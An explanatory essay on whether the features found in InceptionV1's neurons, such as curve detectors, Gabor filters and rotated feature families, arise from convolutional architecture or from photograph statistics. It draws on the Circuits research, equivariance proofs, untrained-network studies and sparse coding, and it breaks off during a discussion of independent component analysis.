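# Architecture or image data: what causes the features found in vision networks

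## What did the InceptionV1 circuits work find, and what could have caused it?

InceptionV1 is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each of about a thousand categories, roughly a hundred of them dog breeds. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described it in a 2015 paper. It learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet collection. In 2020 and 2021, a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, studied its individual neurons and published their findings in the online journal Distill as a series of articles called Circuits. They found that many of the neurons respond to things a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog. They also proposed that separately trained networks contain the same features.

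That proposal is called universality. Every network the group compared with InceptionV1 was convolutional and learned from photographs, so the evidence leaves open whether the shared features come from convolution, from the photographs, or only from the two together.

### Convolution, features and circuits

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For a filter w and an input I, the output at position (x, y) is

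h(x, y) = max(0, b + Σᵢ Σⱼ w(i, j) · I(x + i, y + j))

where i and j run over the few rows and columns of the filter, b is a constant, and the max sets negative results to zero. A layer holds many filters, and each produces its own output grid, or channel. "Neuron" in the Circuits articles usually means one such channel, so a single neuron covers every position in the image.

The weights w(i, j) do not depend on x or y, which is to say that the same filter acts everywhere. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write this as a constraint on the weight W from channel a at one position to channel b at another:

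W(x₁, y₁, a → x₂, y₂, b) = W(x₁ + Δx, y₁ + Δy, a → x₂ + Δx, y₂ + Δy, b)

Shift both ends of a connection by the same amount and its weight stays the same. The filter is also small, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input, a property called locality. (Neurons in later layers respond to larger areas, because they combine many local outputs.)

Sharing weights across positions makes the layer equivariant to shifts. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if f(g·x) = g·f(x), which means that transforming the input changes the output in a corresponding way. If a cup moves to the right in the photograph, the pattern of activity moves with it, apart from small errors where the network downsamples its grid. Invariance is the stricter condition f(g·x) = f(x), under which the output does not change. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for dog heads whether they face left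 or right, so that neuron is roughly invariant to mirroring.

Vision transformers instead cut the image into square patches and relate them by attention, which updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the others and computes the weights from the patches' content. They use no convolution after the patch step, and a patch can draw on the far corner of the image as easily as on its neighbour. Vision transformers became prominent only after the Circuits series had begun, which partly explains why its comparisons don't include them.

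*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the series, introduced the remaining vocabulary in three claims that it presented as speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can study and understand these circuits. The essay's main example is the circuit for curves. A neuron that detects large curves receives positive weights from neurons that detect smaller curves of similar orientation, and those weights are laid out along the shape of a curve. Neurons for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The third claim is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

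### The findings to explain

Seven findings from the series recur in the argument over causes.

- Gabor filters make up much of the first layer. A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its rim (a sine wave under a bell curve), and it responds most to an edge of one orientation and scale.

- Colour-contrast features respond to one hue on one side of a boundary and the opposite hue on the other. They are common throughout the early layers.

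- Curve detectors respond to curved boundaries at a particular orientation. The set that the group studied most closely sits in a layer called mixed3b and prefers curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

- High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse pattern on the other, as where a sharply focused hummingbird meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) counts fifteen of them in the layer mixed3a.

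- Many features come in families of rotated copies. There are ten curve detectors, for instance, which differ mainly in the angle they prefer, although convolution itself guarantees only shifted copies.

- Weight banding is a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. Petrov, Voss, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found it in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet, and linked it to how a network pools its final outputs.

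- Branch specialisation occurs in layers that consist of parallel branches. As *Branch Specialization* describes it, neurons with related functions gather in the same branch, and Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports further examples in the network's later layers.

There is no strong reason to expect all seven findings to have the same cause. Gabor filters and curve detectors are individual features, whereas banding and branch specialisation are patterns in how a whole layer's weights or neurons are arranged. Branch specialisation can only occur in a network with branches, whatever images the network is trained on, but the definition of a curve detector does not require convolution.

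The evidence that the features exist in InceptionV1 is good, at least for the best-studied ones. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite each neuron, collected photographs that make it fire, and drew artificial curves. They also rotated images and saw one detector stop firing as the next began. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its neurons responded much as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and orientations. This strongly supports their account of how the circuit works, but it doesn't explain why training produced that circuit, because a hand-built copy shows only that the weights can detect curves.

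### How far the evidence for universality reaches

Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for universality. A researcher should first characterise a feature, then show that many models form that same feature rather than one merely correlated with it. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would often fire together, but they are different features. To establish that circuits are universal, the researcher would also have to find the same structure of weights between the matching features. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence "anecdotal" by this standard. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, ResNetV2-50. They also reported that a couple of low-level features recurred in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, and in models trained on Places365,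 a collection of scene photographs.

The later article on high-low frequency detectors matched detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 to their closest counterparts in InceptionV1. All of them lay between 29% and 33% of the way through their networks. The article also examined how three other networks build these detectors. Each combined a component that responds to high frequencies with one that responds to low frequencies, placed side by side, as InceptionV1 does. This is evidence about circuits as well as features, but only for this one family of detectors. The article has less evidence from networks trained on different images, naming three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on Places.

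These comparisons rule out some causes. AlexNet is shallow by later standards, VGG19 stacks small filters, the Inception networks divide their layers into branches, and residual networks add connections that skip layers. A feature found in all of them does not depend on any one of those designs or on chance in a single training run. The features' presence in the Places365 models suggests that they do not depend on ImageNet's labels either.

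But these comparisons cannot show whether convolution alone produces curve detectors, photographs alone do, or both are necessary. All three hypotheses predict curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. If they predict them with the same probability, finding them does not change the hypotheses' relative odds, and neither would finding them in a hundred more convolutional networks trained on photographs. Places365 shows scenes, whereas ImageNet mostly shows objects, but people took both sets of pictures with cameras, mostly held upright, in a world of solid objects with edges.

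Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be very strong evidence for universality if a feature first discovered in artificial networks were later found in the brain, and they named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) reports on neurons in the visual cortex of mice whose receptive field (the part of the visual scene a neuron responds to) has two parts, each tuned to a different spatial frequency. The resemblance is suggestive but loose. One part of the mouse neuron's field responds to texture and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, whereas both components of the artificial detector respond to frequency in general. Distant neurons in a brain don't have to share weights, so a closer match would be evidence that weight sharing is not a necessary cause. It would not be evidence against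 locality, because neurons in the early visual cortex also respond to small regions.

The answer affects what researchers can carry over from one network to another. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features, which would be much more worth compiling if the features recur widely than if they belong to one kind of architecture. The answer also matters beyond vision, because an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a successor series about language models, predicts many similar structures in networks that use neither convolution nor images.

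### The candidate causes

Architecture is one possible cause. Convolution, depth, filter size, branches and pooling all contribute to a network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others before it has seen data. An effect of architecture doesn't have to come from convolution. For example, AlexNet is convolutional but lacks weight banding.

The images are another possible cause. Photographs have strong statistical regularities. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, edges are more frequent at some orientations than at others, and cameras blur whatever is out of focus. This blur could plausibly favour high-low frequency detectors, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that there might be a synthetic dataset on which they would not arise. There is already a hint that Gabor filters don't require convolution. According to the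 equivariance article by Olah and colleagues, a fully connected network, in which every first-layer neuron has its own weight for every pixel, also learns Gabor filters when it trains on a visual task, though it has to learn them separately at each position.

Both explanations leave out how the network trained. The training recipe comprises the augmentation (random crops, flips and other changes to the images), the optimiser, the regularisation and the schedule. The objective is a further choice. The networks in these comparisons learned to assign labels, and the labels can shape features independently of the pixels: InceptionV1 devotes many neurons to dogs, very likely because ImageNet asks for so many breeds. Even the early layers are sensitive to how training goes. A later reimplementation of InceptionV1 has visibly cleaner first-layer filters than the original, which Olah and colleagues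 attribute to batch normalisation, a step that rescales activity during training. (Batch normalisation sits on the border between recipe and architecture, so a comparison of architectures can easily vary it by accident.)

Finally, some of the agreement or disagreement could come from how the networks were inspected. The researchers sorted neurons into families largely by looking at them, and a person who already knows what a curve detector looks like will find it more readily in the next network. Mathematical tools can also make a pattern look clearer than it is. To reveal the high- and low-frequency components, the researchers split each detector's incoming weights into two factors, and they noted that a narrow layer in InceptionV1 may have made the split look cleaner. They recovered similar factors in networks without that layer, which removes much of the concern in this case.

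Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a feature that the network has. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things; one in InceptionV1 fires for cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. A search through single neurons can then overlook it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the network's early layers with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activity as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers then interpret as features. If two architectures spread the same features across neurons to different degrees, researchers who inspect only single neurons could wrongly conclude that the features differ.

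### A two-by-two comparison

The way to separate architecture from images is to vary them independently. The simplest design uses four networks: one convolutional and one not, each trained once on photographs and once on something else. Let Y be a score for the feature of interest, and write C for convolutional, T for transformer, P for photographs and N for noise. The effect of the data is the average gain from photographs over the two architectures:

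Data effect = ((Y(C,P) − Y(C,N)) + (Y(T,P) − Y(T,N))) / 2

The effect of architecture is the average gain from convolution over the two kinds of image:

Architecture effect = ((Y(C,P) − Y(T,P)) + (Y(C,N) − Y(T,N))) / 2

The interaction measures whether photographs make more difference to one architecture than to the other. It is a difference of differences:

Interaction = (Y(C,P) − Y(C,N)) − (Y(T,P) − Y(T,N))

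An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Let the coverage score Y be the share of orientations for which a network has a curve detector, and suppose the four networks scored as follows.

| Invented coverage scores | Photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Vision transformer | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Training on photographs instead of noise raises the convolutional network's score by 0.8 and the transformer's by 0.7, so the average data effect is 0.75. Convolution adds 0.1 among the networks trained on photographs and nothing among those trained on noise, so the average architecture effect is 0.05. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. With these numbers, the images would be responsible for most of the curve detectors. The Distill comparisons all fall in the top left cell, which holds convolutional networks trained on photographs. Someone who saw only that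 cell's score of 0.9 could not tell whether the convolutional network would also score 0.9 after training on noise.

The transformer trained on noise is at 0.1. Photographs alone add 0.7 to that and convolution alone adds nothing, but the two together add 0.8. The interaction is the extra 0.1 that appears only when both are present.

The two averages become misleading when the interaction is larger. Suppose the convolutional network trained on photographs scored 0.9 and the other three networks scored 0.1. The data effect and the architecture effect would each be 0.4, even though neither cause would raise the score by itself. Suppose instead that the transformer trained on noise scored 0.1 and the other three scored 0.9. Both effects would again be 0.4, but either cause alone would be enough to produce the high score. Only the interaction distinguishes the two cases, at +0.8 in the first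 and −0.8 in the second. The question of what percentage of a feature comes from architecture therefore has no good answer when the interaction is large.

In a real experiment, the sizes of the effects depend on how different the chosen conditions are. Noise is about as unlike a photograph as an image can be, whereas a vision transformer still applies the same weights to every patch and so keeps some of what convolution provides. That imbalance could partly explain a large data effect and a small architecture effect. Noise also has no natural labels, so replacing photographs with it tends to change the training objective too. The training recipe and the method of inspection should stay fixed across all four networks in the table. Varying them too, with two settings each, would require sixteen networks.

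## What does convolution produce before any training?

Before training, a convolutional network's weights are random, and no image has influenced them. Any properties that untrained networks share must therefore come from the architecture or from how their designers draw the random weights. Equivariance to shifts comes from the architecture and holds for any weights.

### Why convolution commutes with translation

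Write p for a position in the image and u for an offset within the filter. Without the constant b and the cut-off at zero, the formula for a convolutional layer becomes

z(p) = Σᵤ w(u) · I(p + u)

Now shift the image by t, so that the new image is I′(p) = I(p − t). The output becomes

z′(p) = Σᵤ w(u) · I′(p + u) = Σᵤ w(u) · I(p + u − t) = z(p − t)

which is the old output shifted by t. Adding b and cutting off at zero treat every position alike, so they preserve the result. If each layer in a stack turns a shifted input into a shifted output, the whole stack does too. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, give essentially the same proof. It never uses the values of w, so it applies equally to a trained network and a random one.

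The proof assumes that the grid has no edges and that the layer computes an output at every position. Real networks break both assumptions. Near the border, a filter reaches past the image, and the network has to fill in the missing pixels, usually with zeros. A shape at the edge can therefore produce a different response from the same shape in the middle.

Stride causes a larger departure from equivariance. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second output. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the effect with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row by one pixel before pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first result. Taking the maximum at every position would have preserved equivariance, so the failure comes from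 discarding every second value.

After one such step, equivariance is exact only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels, and each further step doubles the required multiple. Zhang measured this in a VGG network trained on the 32-pixel-wide photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Images and filters wrapped around at the edges, so padding had no effect. The layers before the first pooling step were perfectly equivariant, and the later ones became progressively less so. After five pooling steps, the smallest shift that preserves exact equivariance is 32 pixels, the full width of the image. Blurring the grid before discarding values restored much of the lost equivariance. In ResNet50, the strongest blur made two shifted copies of a photograph get the same label 2.1 percentage points more often. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a related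 pattern in VGG-based classifiers, whose accuracy peaks when the shift matches the pooling stride.

Invariance needs a further step, such as adding up each channel over all positions at the end of the network. Ignoring the edges, Σₚ h(p − t) = Σₚ h(p), so the total stays the same when the image shifts. A network that instead feeds its last grid into a fully connected layer gives each position its own weight, so a shift can change the output. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) attributes the lack of invariance in ordinary classifiers to such layers and to stride.

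Equivariance is more useful for circuits than invariance. Cohen and Welling point out that invariant features can't be used to determine whether the parts of a pattern are arranged correctly. InceptionV1's detectors for large curves depend on the positions of smaller curves, so they could not get their input from a layer that had already discarded position.

### Nothing ties a filter to its rotated copies

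The same calculation with a rotation comes out differently. Let R be a quarter turn, which maps a square grid onto itself, and let the turned image be I′(p) = I(R⁻¹p). Substituting v = R⁻¹u gives

z′(p) = Σᵤ w(u) · I(R⁻¹p + R⁻¹u) = Σᵥ w(Rv) · I(R⁻¹p + v)

The last expression is the response of a different filter at the turned position. That filter's weights, w(Rv), are the original filter's weights after a quarter turn the other way. The channel is equivariant to the rotation only if w(Rv) = w(v) for every v, which means that the filter looks the same after a quarter turn. A filter for vertical edges does not meet this condition.

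A layer can still be equivariant as a whole if a second channel has the first one's weights turned once, a third has them turned twice, and so on. Turning the image then moves the activity from one channel to the next. Cohen and Welling note that if an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, its stack of channels is equivariant even though the individual channels are not. But the network has to learn those copies, because weight sharing doesn't constrain how one channel's weights relate to another's.

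The same applies to mirrored copies, with a reflection in place of R. A rescaled copy needs a filter of a different size or a later layer that covers more of the image. A change of hue alters the three colour values at each pixel, but sharing weights across positions does not relate a filter's three sets of colour weights to one another.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* describes families of features that are rotated copies of one another, such as ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. Weight sharing across positions cannot have produced all ten, because the network would still be translation equivariant if the weights of nine of them were set to zero. It may have made them easier to learn, since the network needed only one copy at each angle instead of one at each angle and position.

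Other observations by Olah and colleagues fit this conclusion. Some families are missing a rotated copy, and members of a family can differ slightly in their wiring. An architecture that enforced the copies would allow neither. Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers, but in the middle layers they become less prominent and left-right pairs, such as detectors of dogs' snouts, become prevalent. Convolution works the same way in all of these layers, so it cannot explain the change. A plausible reason is that edges in photographs can lie at any angle, while dogs face left or right far more often than they appear upside down. A training recipe that flips photographs horizontally at random would also favor left-right pairs, so the pattern does not show whether the images or the recipe caused it.

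Olah and colleagues also built a network that did enforce the copies. Half of its neurons were constrained to form sets of sixteen rotated copies, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. The network was loosely modelled on InceptionV1 and trained on ImageNet. They described its accuracy as abysmal, because they made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves and oriented fur. The architecture fixed how many copies each feature had, and training determined that curves would be among those features. The curves themselves could still depend on the network's convolutional architecture or on the photographs it learned from.

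There is also a theoretical reason to think the task could produce such families. A picture of a dog keeps its label when mirrored, so a good classifier's overall function is roughly invariant to mirroring. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant (invariance is a special case), some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The theorem assumes that the function determines the weights in an appropriate sense. In *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, Bökman and Kahl show that the layers need not be equivariant in general, but conjecture that they will be in convolutional networks trained to be equivariant. If that is right, symmetry in the images and labels could produce symmetrical families of neurons. This would explain mirrored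 pairs better than it explains rotated curve detectors, because few photographs in ImageNet are upside down.

### Random initial weights favour no quarter turn

The random starting weights might still tilt the network towards some orientations. Designers usually draw them independently from a single distribution q centred on zero, so the probability density of a whole filter is the product

P(w) = Πᵤ q(w(u))

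Rotating a square filter by 90 degrees only rearranges its weights, so the product of their probability densities stays the same. Each random filter is therefore exactly as likely as its three rotated versions. One filter may respond more strongly to vertical edges by chance, but over many initialisations none of the four orientations is favoured.

Training preserves this balance if each image is equally likely to appear in any of the four orientations and the layers treat those orientations alike. So if many separately trained networks all have more detectors for horizontal edges than for vertical ones, the cause must be largely the images or the training recipe. Training on randomly rotated photographs would test this. The architecture can also contribute slightly, because padding and stride can treat the sides of the image unequally.

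The argument applies only to quarter turns. On a square grid, diagonal neighbours are √2 times as far apart as horizontal ones, and a square filter extends furthest at its corners. A preference for upright edges over diagonal ones could therefore come from the architecture. The ten curve detectors are less than a quarter turn apart, so we can infer little about their exact angles from the grid's symmetry.

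The product also stays the same when the weights are rearranged, so a filter shaped like a curve is no more likely than the same numbers in a meaningless order. The chance that the signs of the 25 weights in a 5×5 filter match a given pattern is 1 in 2²⁵, or about one in 34 million. Approximate matches are more common, but the curve detectors in mixed3b also depend on coordinated weights in several earlier layers, and independent random weights would be coordinated only by chance.

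Measurements show that training changes first-layer filters a great deal. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the combined response of a network's first-layer filters to each spatial frequency, from broad gradients to fine detail. Random filters responded about equally to all frequencies, whereas trained ones responded most to intermediate frequencies. In a VGG network, the correlation between the response profiles before and after training was close to zero on each of three image collections (between −0.18 and −0.04). The correlation between networks trained from different random starts was 0.97 or higher. Networks therefore acquire this shared profile in training.

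Chowers and Weiss then froze the first layer at its random values and trained the rest. Deep VGG networks performed almost as well on CIFAR-10 as they did when every layer was trained, apparently because later layers compensated. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has Gabor filters in its first layer.

### What random filters can do

Untrained networks can nevertheless produce useful responses. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a simple unit that applies one filter across a patch of the image, squares the results and adds them up. They asked which patch, at a fixed total strength, would excite the unit most. If the filter wraps around at the edges, the problem becomes easy when the patch is written as a sum of waves. Up to a constant, the unit's activity is

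Σₖ |F(k)|² · |X(k)|²

where k runs over the frequencies and orientations of the waves, and F(k) and X(k) are the strengths of wave k in the filter and in the patch. With a fixed total to spend, the best patch puts everything into the wave where |F(k)| is largest. The favourite input is therefore a pattern of regular stripes, even when the filter is pure noise. The stripes can sit at any offset, which makes the unit insensitive to small shifts. Without the wrap-around the result holds approximately, with an error that shrinks as the patch grows.

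This is compatible with the flat profile that Chowers and Weiss found. A collection of random filters covers all frequencies about equally, but each filter has a strongest frequency by chance, and a unit that squares and sums the filter's outputs responds most to that frequency.

This result bears on Gabor filters, which are also striped. A researcher who generated an ideal image for each pooled unit would find stripes even in an untrained network. In the first layer of a trained network, however, the weights themselves are striped when plotted, and random pooling does not explain that. It explains curve detectors even less. A pooled unit with random weights responds most strongly to straight stripes, unless several waves tie for strongest, and a curve is not a single wave.

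Saxe and colleagues also measured how much convolution helps. They took eleven versions of the architecture with random weights and compared each with a counterpart that used a different random filter at every location. They then trained a linear classifier to identify objects from each network's outputs. Using the same filter at every location raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points on grey images of toys from the NORB collection and 1.5 points on grey CIFAR-10 images. Both kinds of network did significantly better than a classifier working on raw pixels, which scored 72.6% on NORB and 28.2% on CIFAR-10. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from the local filters, squaring and pooling that both kinds shared.

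Training improved accuracy further, by an amount that depended on the task. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the best trained network reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%. On the full NORB task, a random network scored 95.2%, while a trained network of similar design with a third as many channels scored 96.1%. Some trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. The networks were shallow and the images small, so the gap between trained and random networks could be much larger on a task like ImageNet.

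### The deep image prior

Convolution can also favour image-like outputs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used a network that generates pictures. They gave it a fixed block of random noise z as input, started from random weights θ, and adjusted the weights until the output f(z) resembled a single target picture x₀. Gradient descent reduced the squared error

E(θ) = ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

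The network had about two million weights and could eventually reproduce almost any target, including noise, but it learned some targets faster than others. The error fell quickly when the target was a photograph, with or without added noise, and much more slowly when it was pure noise or a photograph with its pixels shuffled. Shuffling changes only the spatial arrangement of the colour values, so the network must have been sensitive to that arrangement.

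This makes the network useful for repairing pictures. If x₀ is a noisy photograph, the network reproduces the photograph before the noise, so stopping early gives a cleaner image. Ulyanov and colleagues measured how close the results were to the original images using peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. On nine noisy test images, the method scored 31.00 after averaging over iterations and over two runs, while CBM3D, a leading method that involves no learning, scored 31.42. When enlarging pictures fourfold, the method scored 29.90 and 27.00 on two standard test sets. Ordinary bicubic interpolation scored 28.43 and 26.05, and a network trained on many photographs scored 32.10 and 28.53. The untrained network thus achieved roughly two fifths of the trained network's gain over interpolation.

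The effect depends on other details of the architecture besides convolution. Deeper networks were better at filling gaps in a picture, while connections that skip layers made the results much worse. The optimiser and the stopping point also matter. In one example, the network removed compression artefacts after 2,400 steps but had begun to reproduce them by 50,000.

The weights of an "untrained" network do change here, but they adapt to a single picture, so the general preference for photographs over noise cannot have come from other photographs. According to *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), methods of this kind rely on broad properties such as smoothness. The network's repeated upsampling probably contributes by spreading each value on a coarse grid over neighbouring pixels. InceptionV1 works in the opposite direction, from a picture to a label,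 and may not have the same preference.

The experiment shows that architecture and photographs are less separate than the two-by-two table suggests. A convolutional generator already favours images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in photographs. This does not imply that the generator contains edge or curve detectors, since smoothness is a much weaker property than the presence of curved boundaries.

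### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

The most direct recent comparison of untrained architectures comes from neuroscience. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, took convolutional, transformer and fully connected networks that had learned from no images, and asked how well each could predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. Such a study shows the same images to the network and to the animal or person, and then fits a linear readout:

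ŷ(s) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · aⱼ(s)

Here aⱼ(s) is the activity of unit j in the network for image s, and ŷ(s) is the predicted response at one site in the brain. The researchers choose the weights β to fit that site's responses to some of the images, and score the predictions on the others.

The convolutional networks improved when pooling compressed the spatial grid and additional channels greatly increased the number of random features. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes a last layer widened by orders of magnitude, and predictions strikingly close to those of classic pretrained models. The same changes helped transformers and fully connected networks comparatively little, and did little for convolutional networks with selected parts of their design disabled. This is good evidence that architecture has an effect, because untrained networks cannot differ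 in their training images or training recipe. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, conclude more cautiously that structure alone can help explain the match.

Other comparisons are less consistent. Farahat (2025), in a doctoral thesis, found that sufficiently complex random networks predict early visual cortex well but late visual cortex poorly. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with responses to 62 object images in inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, and reported good predictions after both training and fitting. By contrast, *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained…* reports that an untrained variant of AlexNet matched that area better than its trained versions. That study measured representational similarity,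 the extent to which images that evoke similar responses in the brain also do so in the network. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement.

Architecture search can also fit a network to brain data without training its weights. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes random-weight networks that matched the brain better than pretrained classifiers did, but an evolutionary search had chosen their architectures for that match. Their scores therefore overstate what convolution would give by itself.

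None of these scores shows that an untrained network has curve detectors. Suppose a wide random network accurately predicts the activity of a site in the cortex that responds to curves at one angle. The prediction is a weighted sum over perhaps thousands of units, each of which may respond to several unrelated patterns. The weights β that combine these units into a response to curves came from the brain recordings. An unrestricted linear readout could make exactly the same predictions from any invertible mixture Ma of the activities a, so the score cannot identify what the individual units detect.

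β defines a direction in activation space, and a feature may be such a direction. If some weighted sum of the random units responds to curves, the untrained network therefore has a curve feature in a weak sense. But a wide enough random layer contains directions for a great many properties, including ones that no trained network would use. The Circuits articles claimed more than this for InceptionV1. They claimed that its curve detectors are individual neurons, that specific weights build them from smaller curves, and that later layers use them to detect circles. In an untrained network, the later weights are random and give the curve direction no special role. To find curve detectors there, a researcher would have to repeat the Circuits tests on individual units and their incoming weights.

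## What do image statistics produce without convolution?

Convolution restricts weights to small regions by design, but a method without this restriction can also produce local weights if distant pixels in the images are redundant.

### Local weights from pixel correlations

Suppose each pixel in a long row has mean zero and variance one, and the correlation between two pixels is 0.9 to the power of their distance. Neighbours then have a correlation of 0.9, and pixels ten steps apart still have one of 0.35. The task is to estimate one pixel, x₀, as a weighted sum of all the others, however distant, with the smallest possible mean squared error.

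The best estimate leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every other pixel. Otherwise, changing the weight on some pixel would reduce the error further. Try an estimate that uses only the two neighbours of x₀, each with weight a. The covariance between its error and a pixel k steps to the right is

0.9ᵏ − a(0.9ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.9ᵏ⁺¹) = 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ · (0.9 − 1.81a)

This is zero for every k if a = 0.9/1.81 = 0.497, and by symmetry the same holds on the left. The two neighbours each get a weight of 0.497, and all other pixels get zero. The error variance is 1 − 2 · 0.9 · 0.9/1.81 = 0.19/1.81 = 0.105. The pixel ten steps away is correlated with x₀, but including it doesn't improve a prediction that already uses the two neighbours.

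If we shuffle the row with the same permutation for every image, the correlations move with the pixels. The best estimate of x₀ therefore still gives a weight of 0.497 to each of its two original neighbours, wherever they are now, and the error variance is still 0.105. A convolutional filter three pixels wide would do much worse, because the pixels now next to x₀ are usually almost uncorrelated with it. The weights in the original row were local only because the most informative pixels were nearby.

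The sharp cut-off after one pixel depends on correlations that decay exponentially, and other patterns of decay spread the weights further. Noise also spreads them, because the estimate has to average more pixels when each one is noisier. When every pixel, including x₀, carries independent noise and the task is to recover the clean value of x₀, the best weights are multiplied by a constant factor with each step away from x₀. This factor is 0.26 when the noise variance is 0.1, 0.63 when it is 1, and 0.84 when it is 10.

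### Why correlations alone give waves

Correlations lead to a very different result when the task is to describe whole images. Principal component analysis looks for patterns at right angles to one another along which the images vary most. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between all pairs of pixels. Suppose the covariance of pixels p and q depends only on their separation, c(p − q), and the row wraps around at its ends. Multiplying the matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

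Σ_q c(p − q) · exp(ikq) = [Σ_d c(d) · exp(−ikd)] · exp(ikp)

The bracket does not depend on p, so the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant. The principal components are therefore waves that extend across the whole row. This is compatible with the local weights in the worked example, because a narrow bump is a sum of many waves.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, computed the principal components of 8×8 patches from photographs of natural scenes. The components were not localised, and they looked identical to those of images in which every wave had its natural strength but a random phase (a random sideways shift). Randomising the phases preserves the correlations between pixels but destroys edges, which need many waves to line up. A method that uses only correlations therefore cannot distinguish a photograph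 from this kind of noise.

Once the data have been whitened, meaning transformed so that all components are uncorrelated and have variance one, correlations give no reason to prefer waves over edge-like patterns or even meaningless mixtures. Any rotation R leaves the covariance of whitened data unchanged, because R I Rᵀ = I. A preference among these patterns therefore has to come from higher-order statistics, which describe how more than two pixels vary together or how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

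### Sparse codes and independent components

Olshausen and Field used such statistics by looking for a sparse code, in which a few patterns out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote an image as a sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and minimised

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity spread over many coefficients, with λ setting the weight of the penalty and σ the scale of the coefficients. One penalty the paper used was S(u) = log(1 + u²). With σ = 1, two coefficients of 2 give a penalty of 2 log 5 = 3.2, while a single coefficient of √8, which has the same sum of squares, gives log 9 = 2.2.

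Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches cut from ten photographs of the American Northwest. For each patch, the algorithm found the best coefficients, then adjusted the patterns by gradient descent. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, closely resembling Gabor filters.

Olshausen and Field also ran the same algorithm on artificial images composed of a few isolated pixels, gratings or Gabor patterns. It recovered those components in each case, even when they were gratings that filled the whole patch. The local filters it learned from photographs must therefore reflect something in the photographs.

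Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters with independent component analysis in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes Are Edge Filters* (1997). Their method multiplies a patch x by a square matrix W, whose rows are the filters, and adjusts W to make the outputs u = Wx as statistically independent as possible. The objective to maximise can be written as

J(W) = log |det W| + Σᵢ E[log p(uᵢ)]

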